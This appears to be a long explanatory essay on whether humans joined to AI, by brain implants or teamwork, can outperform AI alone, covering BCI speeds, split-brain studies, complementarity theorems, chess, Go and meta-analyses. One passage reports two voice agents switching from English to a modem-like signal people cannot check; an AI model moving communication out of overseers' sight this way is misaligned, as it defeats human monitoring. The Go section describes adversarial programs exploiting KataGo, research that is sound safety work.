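The participant in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences, kept a full-time job and talked with his family. He marked 53 percent of the sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13 percent, and rated 26 percent as mostly correct. The remaining sentences, about 8 percent, were wrong.

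In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 percent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he tried to speak aloud, accuracy was above 99 percent at about 31 words a minute. Only mouthing the words tired him less and raised his speed to about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 percent.

A different implant turns attempted speech into a voice. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that sound begins about a second after the attempt, and that the implant reaches 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. With a list of 50 set phrases it reaches 90.9 words a minute but carries less information, because choosing one phrase from 50 takes only about 5.6 bits. If the phrases average five words, the user sends about 1.7 bits per second, less than half as much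 as at the slower speed.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that detects attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. One participant typed 110 characters (22 words) a minute, or about 1.8 bits per second, with 1.6 percent of words wrong.

Engineers usually test cursor control by having the user pick targets from a grid, which gives a bit rate directly. Card and colleagues' participant reached 2.90 bits per second, which is impressive partly because his electrodes are in a speech area of the brain. An earlier paper on the same kind of control, *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, reports that the cursor needed only 40 seconds of calibration. Neuralink announced in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh, its first user, had reached 8.0 bits per second on a similar task.

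The records of a few years ago were almost as fast but had many more errors. In 2021, a participant produced 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. In 2023, one speech implant reached 62 words a minute but got nearly a quarter of them wrong, and another reached 78 with a much smaller vocabulary. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation. Since 2023, researchers have mostly improved accuracy and reliability, and speed has hardly changed.

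These results are life-changing for someone who can't speak, but they give a healthy person no reason to have surgery, because an expert typist conveys information about twice as fast as the best speech implant. They also don't settle the argument between Musk and his critics. The users have severe paralysis, and their implants read commands that the brain prepares for the mouth or hand, so the implants presumably run at about the speed of those movements. To find a faster signal, researchers would have to decode meaning before the brain turns it into movement. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan et al., 2026) surveys early attempts at this and warns that scores from different tasks aren't comparable. Picking the right sentence from a short list, for example, is different from transcribing someone's thoughts.

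Decoding meanings also makes it harder to tell whether the words come from the person or the language model. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly warns that a language model can produce a fluent sentence with little support from the neural signal. Card and colleagues' participant rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct". Its grammar is perfect, so only the participant could say which part was wrong.

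### Writing into the brain

Sending information from the machine to the person is harder, and so far engineers have mostly produced sensations. Cochlear implants are the most successful example. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes systems that return touch and pressure to the user of an artificial limb by stimulating the cortex or the nerves. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues found that a paralyzed man moved objects with a robot arm in about half the time when he could feel its grip.

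Sight has been more difficult. Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. They recommended that a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since a person would use only a few bits of it. In October 2025, however, Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a retinal chip with 378 pixels for people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 patients they tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better, and many could read letters and words again, though their reading was slow and blurry.

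Stimulators for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease also send signals into the brain. They regulate its activity and don't deliver any message.

No one has yet written a fact into a person's memory. Jiang argues that skills would be especially hard to upload because they aren't held in the brain alone. If a surgeon could copy a pianist's cortical activity into a beginner, the copied activity would have to match the beginner's hands, muscles and sense of touch, none of which have had the practice. Stimulation might speed up the practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be uploaded, so the main argument on that question is still Bostrom's point that the reader of a physics textbook has to understand it.

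Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Passing that lifetime's knowledge on to a machine at the same speed would take another 100 years.

### The machine on the same scale

Musk compares people, at under a bit per second, with AI, at trillions of bits per second. The ratio doesn't mean much, because it counts choices for people and raw signal for AI. A person's raw signal is surprisingly large. The cones of one eye produce 1.6 billion bits per second, about six times the download speed The New York Times gives for a typical American home. To compare choices instead, we have to count the AI's output the same way we count the typist's.

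Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text averaging about four characters in English. Commercial chatbots in 2025 commonly wrote between 50 and 200 tokens a second for each user, so 100 is a reasonable round number. At one bit per character, one copy of an AI produces:

100 tokens per second × 4 characters per token × 1 bit per character = 400 bits per second

Bergey and DeDeo's figure of about four bits per word gives a similar answer, a little over 320.

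| Sender or receiver | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 words per minute | 1.8 |
| Cursor implants | Not in words | 2.9 to 8 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Speaker in conversation | About 196 words per minute | 13 |
| Reader of nonfiction | 238 words per minute | 20 |
| One copy of an AI, writing | 100 tokens per second | 400 |

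One copy therefore writes about 4,800 words a minute, which is about 40 times as fast as an expert types and about 20 times as fast as most people read. This is a large gap, but far smaller than a trillion to one.

It could easily be larger. In May 2025, the chip company Cerebras ran one of Meta's Llama 4 models at about 2,500 tokens per second, or 10,000 bits per second by the same count. A company can also run thousands of copies at once. Their combined output would overstate the number of separate decisions, since copies given similar work write similar things, but no person could read even a small fraction of that output.

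AI systems don't have to use words with each other either. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to a rapid modem-like sound after discovering that they were both AIs. They argue that the pace of language suits human listeners and that machines don't need to keep to it. They also warn that people can no longer check what machines exchange this way.

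All these figures are limited because counting bits treats every choice as equally important. An AI's 400 bits per second may include a lot of polite filler, while a person's 10 may include the decision to abandon the project. The figures measure how many bits can get through, but not how far a few well-chosen bits can steer a much larger process.

### Joining two halves

The discussion so far has treated the person and the machine as two parties sending messages. The more ambitious hope for a tight hybrid is that a wide enough link would make them one mind. The brain has a natural example of such a link in the corpus callosum, a thick band of about 200 million nerve fibers that joins its left and right halves.

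The corpus callosum would carry roughly 1.6 billion bits per second if each of its 200 million or so fibers carried four signals a second, the average for neurons, and each signal carried about two bits, as Zheng and Meister estimate. The true amount is probably lower, because neighboring fibers carry overlapping information. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibers in the corpus callosum.

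Surgeons have sometimes cut this band to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested people who had undergone the operation. When an experimenter flashed a picture on the left, so that only the right half of the brain received it, the patient would typically report seeing nothing. Yet the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out the matching object. In one test, the left half saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half, which controls speech, hadn't seen the snow and made up a reason.

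These results suggest that the two halves of a brain can work as partly separate thinkers when the link between them is cut. Scientists still disagree about how separate they are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report a shape anywhere in their field of view, by speaking or with either hand, but couldn't tell whether shapes on opposite sides matched. The team concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

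A much thinner link may be enough. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues studied a patient whose surgeons had left about a centimeter of the corpus callosum intact at the back. The two halves of the patient's brain still coordinated their activity almost normally. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build such a link, though that centimeter still contains many millions of fibers.

Joining the two halves of a brain doesn't make them faster, however. People with an intact corpus callosum still type, talk and solve Rubik's cubes at about 10 bits per second. The link even seems to slow them down in visual search. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues asked people to find a target among other shapes. Split-brain patients searched nearly twice as fast when the shapes were spread over both sides of their view, as if each half of the brain were searching its own side. People with intact brains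 gained nothing from the spread. A link like this seems to give people a single focus of attention, but it may also take away their ability to do two things at once.

To build something similar between a brain and a computer, engineers would need millions of connections spread over much of the cortex. These would have to work in both directions for decades without damaging it. Engineers would also need a machine that could use the brain's signals. The two halves of a brain have nearly the same layout and the same kinds of cells, and they have exchanged signals since before birth. A language model shares none of this with a cortex. mdserruya's essay proposes building an artificial partner out of circuits like the brain's own, which would develop alongside the person's brain. That might solve the problem of translating between brain and machine, but the partner would be very different from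 the AI that people hope to keep up with.

Growing up together does seem to help two brains share information. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They are still two people with different tastes, and nobody has shown that they think faster or better than other twins.

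A fused hybrid would also have the timing problem of Pugnet's phase-locked hybrid. If the machine half avoided it by running ahead of the brain, most of the thinking would happen without the brain, and the two would again be exchanging messages.

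## What a slower, weaker partner can add in principle

An AI working with a person can ignore the person's messages. If it ignored all of them, the hybrid would produce exactly what the AI would have produced alone. So the hybrid can't do worse than the same AI alone, provided that ignoring the person doesn't slow or otherwise hinder the AI, and that the AI ignores the person whenever listening would make the result worse. This is the deferral argument, and it holds however slow or weak the person is.

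But the argument guarantees only a tie. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the related question of why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, we should involve people who would do best by always taking an AI's advice. A hybrid can beat its own AI only if the person's input sometimes changes the answer for the better.

### Free advice

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that supports the deferral argument. It states that someone who can get free information before making a decision should expect to do at least as well with it as without it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

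Suppose an AI is booking dinner for a visitor. A seafood restaurant is worth 10 points if the visitor eats fish and nothing otherwise, and a pizzeria is worth 6 points either way. The AI puts the chance that the visitor eats fish at 70 percent. If it has to book now, it should choose seafood, for an expected 7 points. If it can first ask a colleague who knows the visitor, it can book seafood after a yes and pizza after a no, for an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points. The colleague's answer carries less than one bit of information and raises the expected score by 1.8 points.

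In general, let *p*ₖ be the probability of getting answer *k*, and let *u*ⱼₖ be the expected value of action *j* after that answer. Then:

maxⱼ Σₖ *p*ₖ*u*ⱼₖ ≤ Σₖ *p*ₖ maxⱼ *u*ⱼₖ

The AI chooses one action on the left side without knowing the answer, and the best action for each answer on the right. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best for every answer, so advice that could never change the decision has no value.

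Skyrms points out that the proof assumes asking has no drawback of its own and does not change the situation. To illustrate the second assumption, he recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler gives the usual reply that such exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning.

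Delay is the most obvious hidden drawback of a hybrid. If the AI would lose more than 1.8 points by waiting for the colleague, it should book without asking.

The proof also assumes that the decision-maker will interpret the answer correctly and act on it sensibly. Suppose the colleague has never met the visitor and answers at random, but the AI follows the answer anyway. It will then book seafood half the time and pizza half the time, for an expected 6.5 points, which is worse than not asking. The AI therefore needs a reliable rule for when to use the colleague's answer. In many real hybrids the person makes the final decision, so they need a reliable rule for when to leave the AI's choice unchanged.

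### Something the AI doesn't have

To improve on the AI, a person must either know something it doesn't or make different mistakes. They needn't be more accurate overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple model in which an outcome *Y* depends on two things and some noise:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

The algorithm has only *X* and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both *X* and *U*, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, but only the expert has any information about *U*. In an emergency room, *X* might be a patient's test results and *U* might be how the patient looked and sounded.

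Alur and colleagues also devised a test for whether experts have such knowledge. They pair patients whose recorded data are nearly identical, then randomly swap the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors were using only the recorded data, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit clearly better, the doctors probably knew something that wasn't in the data. They found evidence of this for patients with internal bleeding, even though the standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

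*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) extends the idea to cases that no algorithm in a given class can tell apart. Within such a group, human judgment can improve on every algorithm in the class. But this advantage depends on the algorithms' inputs and abilities. The emergency room risk score used nine inputs. An AI with audio and video of the patient would have some of the doctor's information, and the doctor would have less to add.

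The person can help even without knowing anything the AI doesn't. Two people who measure the same room will usually get a better figure by averaging, because one may read the tape a little high and the other a little low. Averaging won't correct errors they share, such as those from using the same stretched tape.

### Ashby's amplifier

A person can communicate useful knowledge at only about ten bits per second. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a reason to think this might be plenty. He wanted machines to amplify intelligence as they already amplified a worker's strength.

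He treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from all possible answers. A child doodling at random might write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, but would write false equations just as readily, because the child lacks the ability to select. That equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 characters, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, so picking out the right one takes about 73 bits of information.

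Since *k* bits can pick one option out of 2ᵏ, a person sending ten bits per second could select one of 2⁷³ strings in about seven seconds. In a hundred seconds they could select one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A small selection can also set off and steer a larger one. In Ashby's example, a man who needs a plumber knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which takes one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes 15.6 bits.

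So a person can have a large effect through a narrow link, but only if they can tell good options from bad ones. Someone could send the 73 bits for the equation in seven seconds only if they already knew the equation. If the secretary knew more about plumbers than the man did, she would do better to choose one herself.

The same difficulty arises when a person has to find the best of 1,000 unfamiliar reports. Ten bits are enough to identify it, because the person can repeatedly split the reports in half and choose the half that contains the best one. But to make even the first choice, they would have to read all 1,000 reports, which takes far longer than making ten choices.

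Ashby thought many problems would be easier than this because people could solve them in parts. A design with 1,000 components and 100 options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test. But if each component can be judged separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one per second they would take a little over a day. A person with good judgment about components could therefore steer a search through an enormous number of designs. They would improve on the AI alone, however, only if their judgment added something to the AI's own tests.

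### Checking answers you couldn't have found

People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117 would take most people a long time by hand, but they could check the answer 1,009 × 1,013 in a minute.

Mathematicians have gone furthest in making hard answers easy to check. Many now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, explain that a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a professor, a student or an AI. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted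 zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

This lets people rely on proofs they could never have found, but it does little to help a hybrid beat its own AI, because the kernel does the checking and an AI working alone can run it too.

The person can still check whether the AI proved what people wanted. Suppose the specification for a compression program requires only that decompressing a file gives back the original. A program that copies files without shrinking them would meet that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Someone has to notice that the specification doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. Even a slow reader can do this, since a specification may be a few lines long when the proof runs to thousands, but an AI could do it too.

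Most work has no checker like Lean's kernel. Nobody can prove that a business plan or an essay is good, and a fluent bad answer may look better than a clumsy good one. The person and the AI both have to rely on imperfect judgment.

### Conditions for complementarity

Several research groups have tried to prove when a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about how the partners combine answers.

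*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides a task into types of case and assumes that on each type the team's average error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Under this assumption, the team can't beat both partners overall if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the team gives the person the same weight on every type.

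In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade how severe a disease is. Half the patients are straightforward and half are complicated. The algorithm is off by 0.2 grades on the straightforward patients and 0.8 on the complicated ones, for an average of 0.5. The doctor is off by 1.15 and 0.35 respectively, for an average of 0.75. If the team gives the doctor a quarter of the weight on straightforward patients and three-quarters on complicated ones, its average error is 0.45, lower than the algorithm's 0.5.

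With the same weights but less specialized partners, the team loses. If the algorithm is off by 0.35 and 0.65 and the doctor by 1 and 0.5, the team's average error is about 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's 0.5. When the algorithm is the better partner overall, the condition for complementarity comes down to:

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) > 0

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of cases of type *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight on the person, and *a*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the algorithm's and the person's errors. The team needs to rely on the person mostly where the person is better.

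Donahue and colleagues' assumption rules out the kind of benefit that comes from averaging two measurements of a room. For example, it excludes the case where the doctor grades a patient one step too high, the algorithm grades the patient one step too low, and the average is exactly right.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two partners who each give a probability for a yes-or-no question. They assume that both are calibrated, meaning that when a partner gives a 60 percent chance of yes, the answer is yes 60 percent of the time. Calibration is not enough for even a sensible team to combine the two safely.

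Suppose an AI and a doctor each examine the same 20 patients, six of whom have a disease. Each partner gives five patients a 60 percent chance of having it, and three of those do have it. Each gives the other 15 patients a 20 percent chance, and three of those have it. Both partners are calibrated, and each gets 15 of the 20 diagnoses right. Now suppose only two patients get 60 percent from both partners, and both of those patients are healthy. Each of the six sick patients gets 60 percent from one partner and 20 percent from the other.

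If the team follows whichever partner is more confident, it will tell all six sick patients that they are healthy, because 20 percent is further from even odds than 60 percent. It gets 12 of the 20 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 40 percent for each sick patient, so the team again gets 12 right. But a team that had learned the pattern from earlier patients could diagnose the disease whenever the partners disagreed, and would get all 20 right.

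Peng and colleagues prove that almost any fixed rule for combining two partners' calibrated probabilities can make the team less accurate than either partner alone. The only rules that avoid this in effect always follow the same partner, except that they can defer to the other when that partner is completely certain. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough. This suggests putting one partner in charge of the decisions and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes.

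The theorem is consistent with Good's, which assumes that the decision-maker already knows how much each answer should change its mind. Peng and colleagues' rules are for a decision-maker without that knowledge. A team can get it by recording who was right when the partners disagreed, or can manage without it if the partners' errors are independent. A hybrid facing a new kind of problem may have neither relevant records nor independent errors.

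Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a simpler condition for yes-or-no decisions that assumes nothing about how the partners think. If the AI is the more accurate partner and the team accepts every answer on which both agree, the team is more accurate than either partner if and only if more than half of its overrides of the AI are right. This is because each override either corrects an AI error or introduces a new one.

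That condition is hard to meet when the AI is good. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 26 percent of cases, and the person is right in 8 of those 26, or about 31 percent. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the person is right in only about 4 percent of disagreements. A person who always insists on their own answer will make the team much worse, so they have to recognize the few disagreements in which they are right. Campagner and colleagues examined seven sets of clinical data, and in four of them the overrides did not meet the condition.

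All these results concern partners who already have answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) says its theory doesn't cover conversations that produce new answers. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further, giving procedures that let two parties who see different facts about the same cases interact to make better predictions than either could alone, even if neither can make sense of the other's facts. But none of this mathematics covers a remark that makes the AI think of a completely new approach.

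### Two judges and a thousand drafts

A simple calculation shows how much a weaker judge might add. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 answers to a question, and their quality is normally distributed. The best answer will be, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would gain that much over picking a draft at random.

A judge whose scores correlate at *r* with true quality gains *r* × 3.24 on average. The AI would gain 2.59 by judging its own drafts with a correlation of 0.8, while a person judging them with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 1.62.

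Suppose that each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The variance of a judge's errors is then 1/*r*² − 1, which is 0.5625 for the AI and 3 for the person. The best way to combine the scores is to weight them in inverse proportion to these variances, so the AI's score should count about 5.3 times as much as the person's. The combined score has a correlation of 0.824 with true quality and gains 2.67 standard deviations, which is 0.08, or about 3 percent, more than the AI's score gains alone.

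If the hybrid simply averages the two scores, it gains 2.36, which is worse than the AI's 2.59. Rescaling the scores so that both judges' scores are equally spread out raises the gain to 2.52, which is still worse. The same person therefore helps slightly or hurts, depending on how the scores are weighted.

The table shows what happens with weaker or stronger human judges. The AI alone always gains 2.59.

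| Person's correlation with true quality | Person alone | Both, with the best weighting | Both, with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.71 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 2.62 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.60 | 0.64 |

With the best weighting, the benefit shrinks toward zero as the person's judgment gets weaker, but it never becomes a loss, as the deferral argument implies. If the two judgments are simply averaged, the person needs a correlation of at least 0.61 to help at all, and a very weak judge makes the result much worse.

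The AI could gain as much on its own as it does from the person with a correlation of 0.5 if it wrote and judged about 1,400 drafts instead of 1,000. It could probably write the extra 400 in much less time than the nearly 17 hours the person would need to score 1,000 drafts at a minute each. But the person can provide nearly the whole benefit in 20 minutes by scoring only the AI's own top 20, because the draft with the best combined score is almost certain to be among them.

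The calculation so far has been generous to the person, because two judges of the same drafts will often make the same mistakes. Both might overrate confident writing, for example. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, allow for this. They assume that the partners' scores follow a joint normal distribution, and that the team has learned from earlier examples how good each partner is and how strongly their errors correlate. Let *a* be the strength of the AI's signal compared with its noise, *h* the same for the person, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The strength of the pair is then:

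√[(*a*² + *h*² − 2ρ*ah*) / (1 − ρ²)]

When ρ equals *h*/*a*, this comes to exactly *a*, so the person adds nothing. For the two judges of the drafts, *h*/*a* is about 0.43. If their errors have that correlation, even the best weighting gains nothing from the person's scores.

Steyvers and colleagues compared a human-machine pair with a pair of machines and a pair of humans, which is a tougher test than comparing it with a single machine. In their experiment on recognizing distorted photographs, the correlation between errors was about 0.33 for a person and a machine, and about 0.71 for two different machines. Despite the lower correlation, the human-machine pair did best only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy.

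With those correlations, adding a person whose judgments of drafts correlate at 0.5 with true quality would raise the AI's gain only from 2.59 to 2.60. Adding a second AI judge as good as the first would raise it to 2.66. The person would need a correlation of about 0.69 to be more useful than the second AI. The correlations may well be different for judging drafts with today's models, but the comparison shows that a person who makes different mistakes from the AI must also be more useful than the other second opinions available.

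### Choosing what to think about

Ashby also had the human designer select what the machine should look for. For a machine that redesigns society, he suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and more than £500 a year for every family. Stating these conditions takes far less selection than finding an economy that meets them, but the machine's whole search depends on them.

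But a person can give the unconstrained AI the same goal at the start. The person in a hybrid adds something only when choosing the goal is part of the contest, or when the goal needs to change along the way.

Some choices of goal can be mistaken. A biologist may spend five years on a protein and then discover that it has nothing to do with the disease she is studying. Choosing the most promising of 1,000 research questions takes knowledge and judgment, much like choosing the best of 1,000 drafts. If a hybrid makes a discovery because its human member picked a better question than the AI would have, it seems fair to say that the hybrid out-thought the AI. But an AI can also become the better judge of research questions, and then the same arithmetic as before applies to the person's choice.

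Other goals depend on what somebody wants. If a couple asks for help with their wedding vows, a good draft is largely one they will be happy to say. An AI's ratings of the drafts might have a correlation of 0.8 with how happy they will be, and the couple's own ratings might have a correlation of 0.95. If each picked a favorite from 1,000 drafts, the AI's pick would on average be 2.59 standard deviations better than the average draft, and the couple's would be 3.08 better. A more capable AI could narrow the gap by learning more about the couple, but they would still be the final judges of what they like.

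The hybrid out-thinks its AI here in the sense of getting a better result. But as with the retirement plan, a skeptic could say that the couple supplied data rather than thinking, which they could do without being better thinkers than the AI.

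## What tests of people with AI against AI alone have found

Chess players have tested hybrids against computers for longer than anyone else. In 2005 a person with a laptop could beat one of the strongest machines playing alone. Today's results don't show whether the person adds anything.

### Chess, from León to a hundred percent draws

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov at "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. So the computers helped the weaker player catch up, but neither player faced a computer working alone.

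In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. The entrants included Hydra, a chess supercomputer, and several grandmasters working with computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs using three computers, won. They couldn't judge positions as well as grandmasters, but they were skilled at deciding which moves the programs should examine more deeply and which program to trust when their results differed. Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

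This is still the most famous win for a hybrid, but it wasn't a like-for-like comparison. A fair test would have needed an automatic team with the same three computers, the same programs and a simple rule for settling disagreements. Such a team might have lost too, since programs of the time were poor at long-term planning and people could often see where they were wasting search time. But much of what the amateurs did was allocate computing time, which programmers can automate.

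In chess, hybrids stayed ahead of computers alone for some years. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42. By 2017 a program playing alone had won a freestyle tournament. Chess programs have improved greatly since then, and a person who overrules one is now much more likely to be wrong than right.

Correspondence chess gives the person the best possible conditions. Its international federation allows chess programs, and players have days to choose each move, so waiting for a person does the hybrid almost no harm. The game used to produce clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran player. The 34th final began in December 2024. Twenty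 months later, the players had finished 54 percent of their games, all as draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

The draws are some evidence that players no longer add much to their programs, because we would expect any who did to beat the others now and then. But the draws don't establish that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, so once the programs are good enough, even a much better player can't do better than draw. Every finalist is also a hybrid, so the championship doesn't compare hybrids with an AI alone.

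Other professions may follow correspondence chess, as the essay's author thinks they will, but chess suits machines unusually well. Both players can see the whole board, so the person has no information about the game that the program lacks, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An accountant may have information that the program lacks, such as a client's mention of a divorce over lunch.

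### A hole in a superhuman Go program

Go programs surpassed the best human players in 2016 and 2017. A few years later, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. The attacker won by steering the game toward an unusual kind of position in which KataGo misjudged whether a large group of its own stones was safe.

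People could learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023, without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, a version trained against a series of new attackers, and a program built on a different type of neural network. These stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat each program in more than three-quarters of their games. Most of the new attacks were of the same general type as the old one.

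A machine can therefore be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. This counts against the skeptic's premise that the person adds nothing the machine lacks. But a program, not Pelrine, found the weakness and could exploit it without a person playing, so a team of two programs would also have beaten KataGo. An AI that can read could also have learned the method from the published paper, as Pelrine's imitators did.

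### A hundred and six experiments

In chess and Go, a handful of talented enthusiasts worked with machines they knew well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied more ordinary partnerships in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) whose plan they published in advance. According to the abstract on The Living Library, they searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. They found 106 experiments, with 370 separate comparisons.

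People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone. If the better partner's scores followed a bell curve, the combination's average score would be higher than about 41 percent of them. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows that the results behind this average differed greatly between cases where the person was the better partner and cases where the AI was. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

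These two figures are more useful for the like-for-like comparison than the average is. When the human was the stronger partner, the hybrid beat that human by 0.46, so it clearly beat its own AI by even more. Hybrids with a stronger AI did clearly worse than that AI would have done alone. As AI improves, it becomes the stronger partner on more tasks.

Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, where combining people with AI reduced performance. This may be partly because a person who is writing can keep the AI's good sentences and replace the bad ones, while someone deciding whether a hotel review is fake can only accept or reject the AI's answer.

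We should treat the average with some care. Picking the better partner after seeing both scores sets the bar slightly too high, because a lucky score is more likely to be picked. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Nearly all the AI systems were older and narrower than a modern chatbot.

### The same question with newer AI

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did almost all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The agents screened 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, with 1,955 comparisons. The three researchers acknowledge that their audit of this work was small. They checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked a further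 sample.

People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two partners alone. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. An employer could use the other 397 to decide whether to buy the software, but not whether to keep a person working with it. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. A newer model would score higher on its own, but whether the hybrid's score would rise as much depends on how well people recognize when not to intervene.

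Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This agrees with the theory that a team should rely on the person mainly where the person is better. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Another condition with direct experimental support is that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave people advice from several AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in this respect. People were more likely to do better with the AI than either did alone when the AI was confident mainly in its correct answers. Its confidence helped them choose which answers to override, which it couldn't do if the AI were equally sure of everything.

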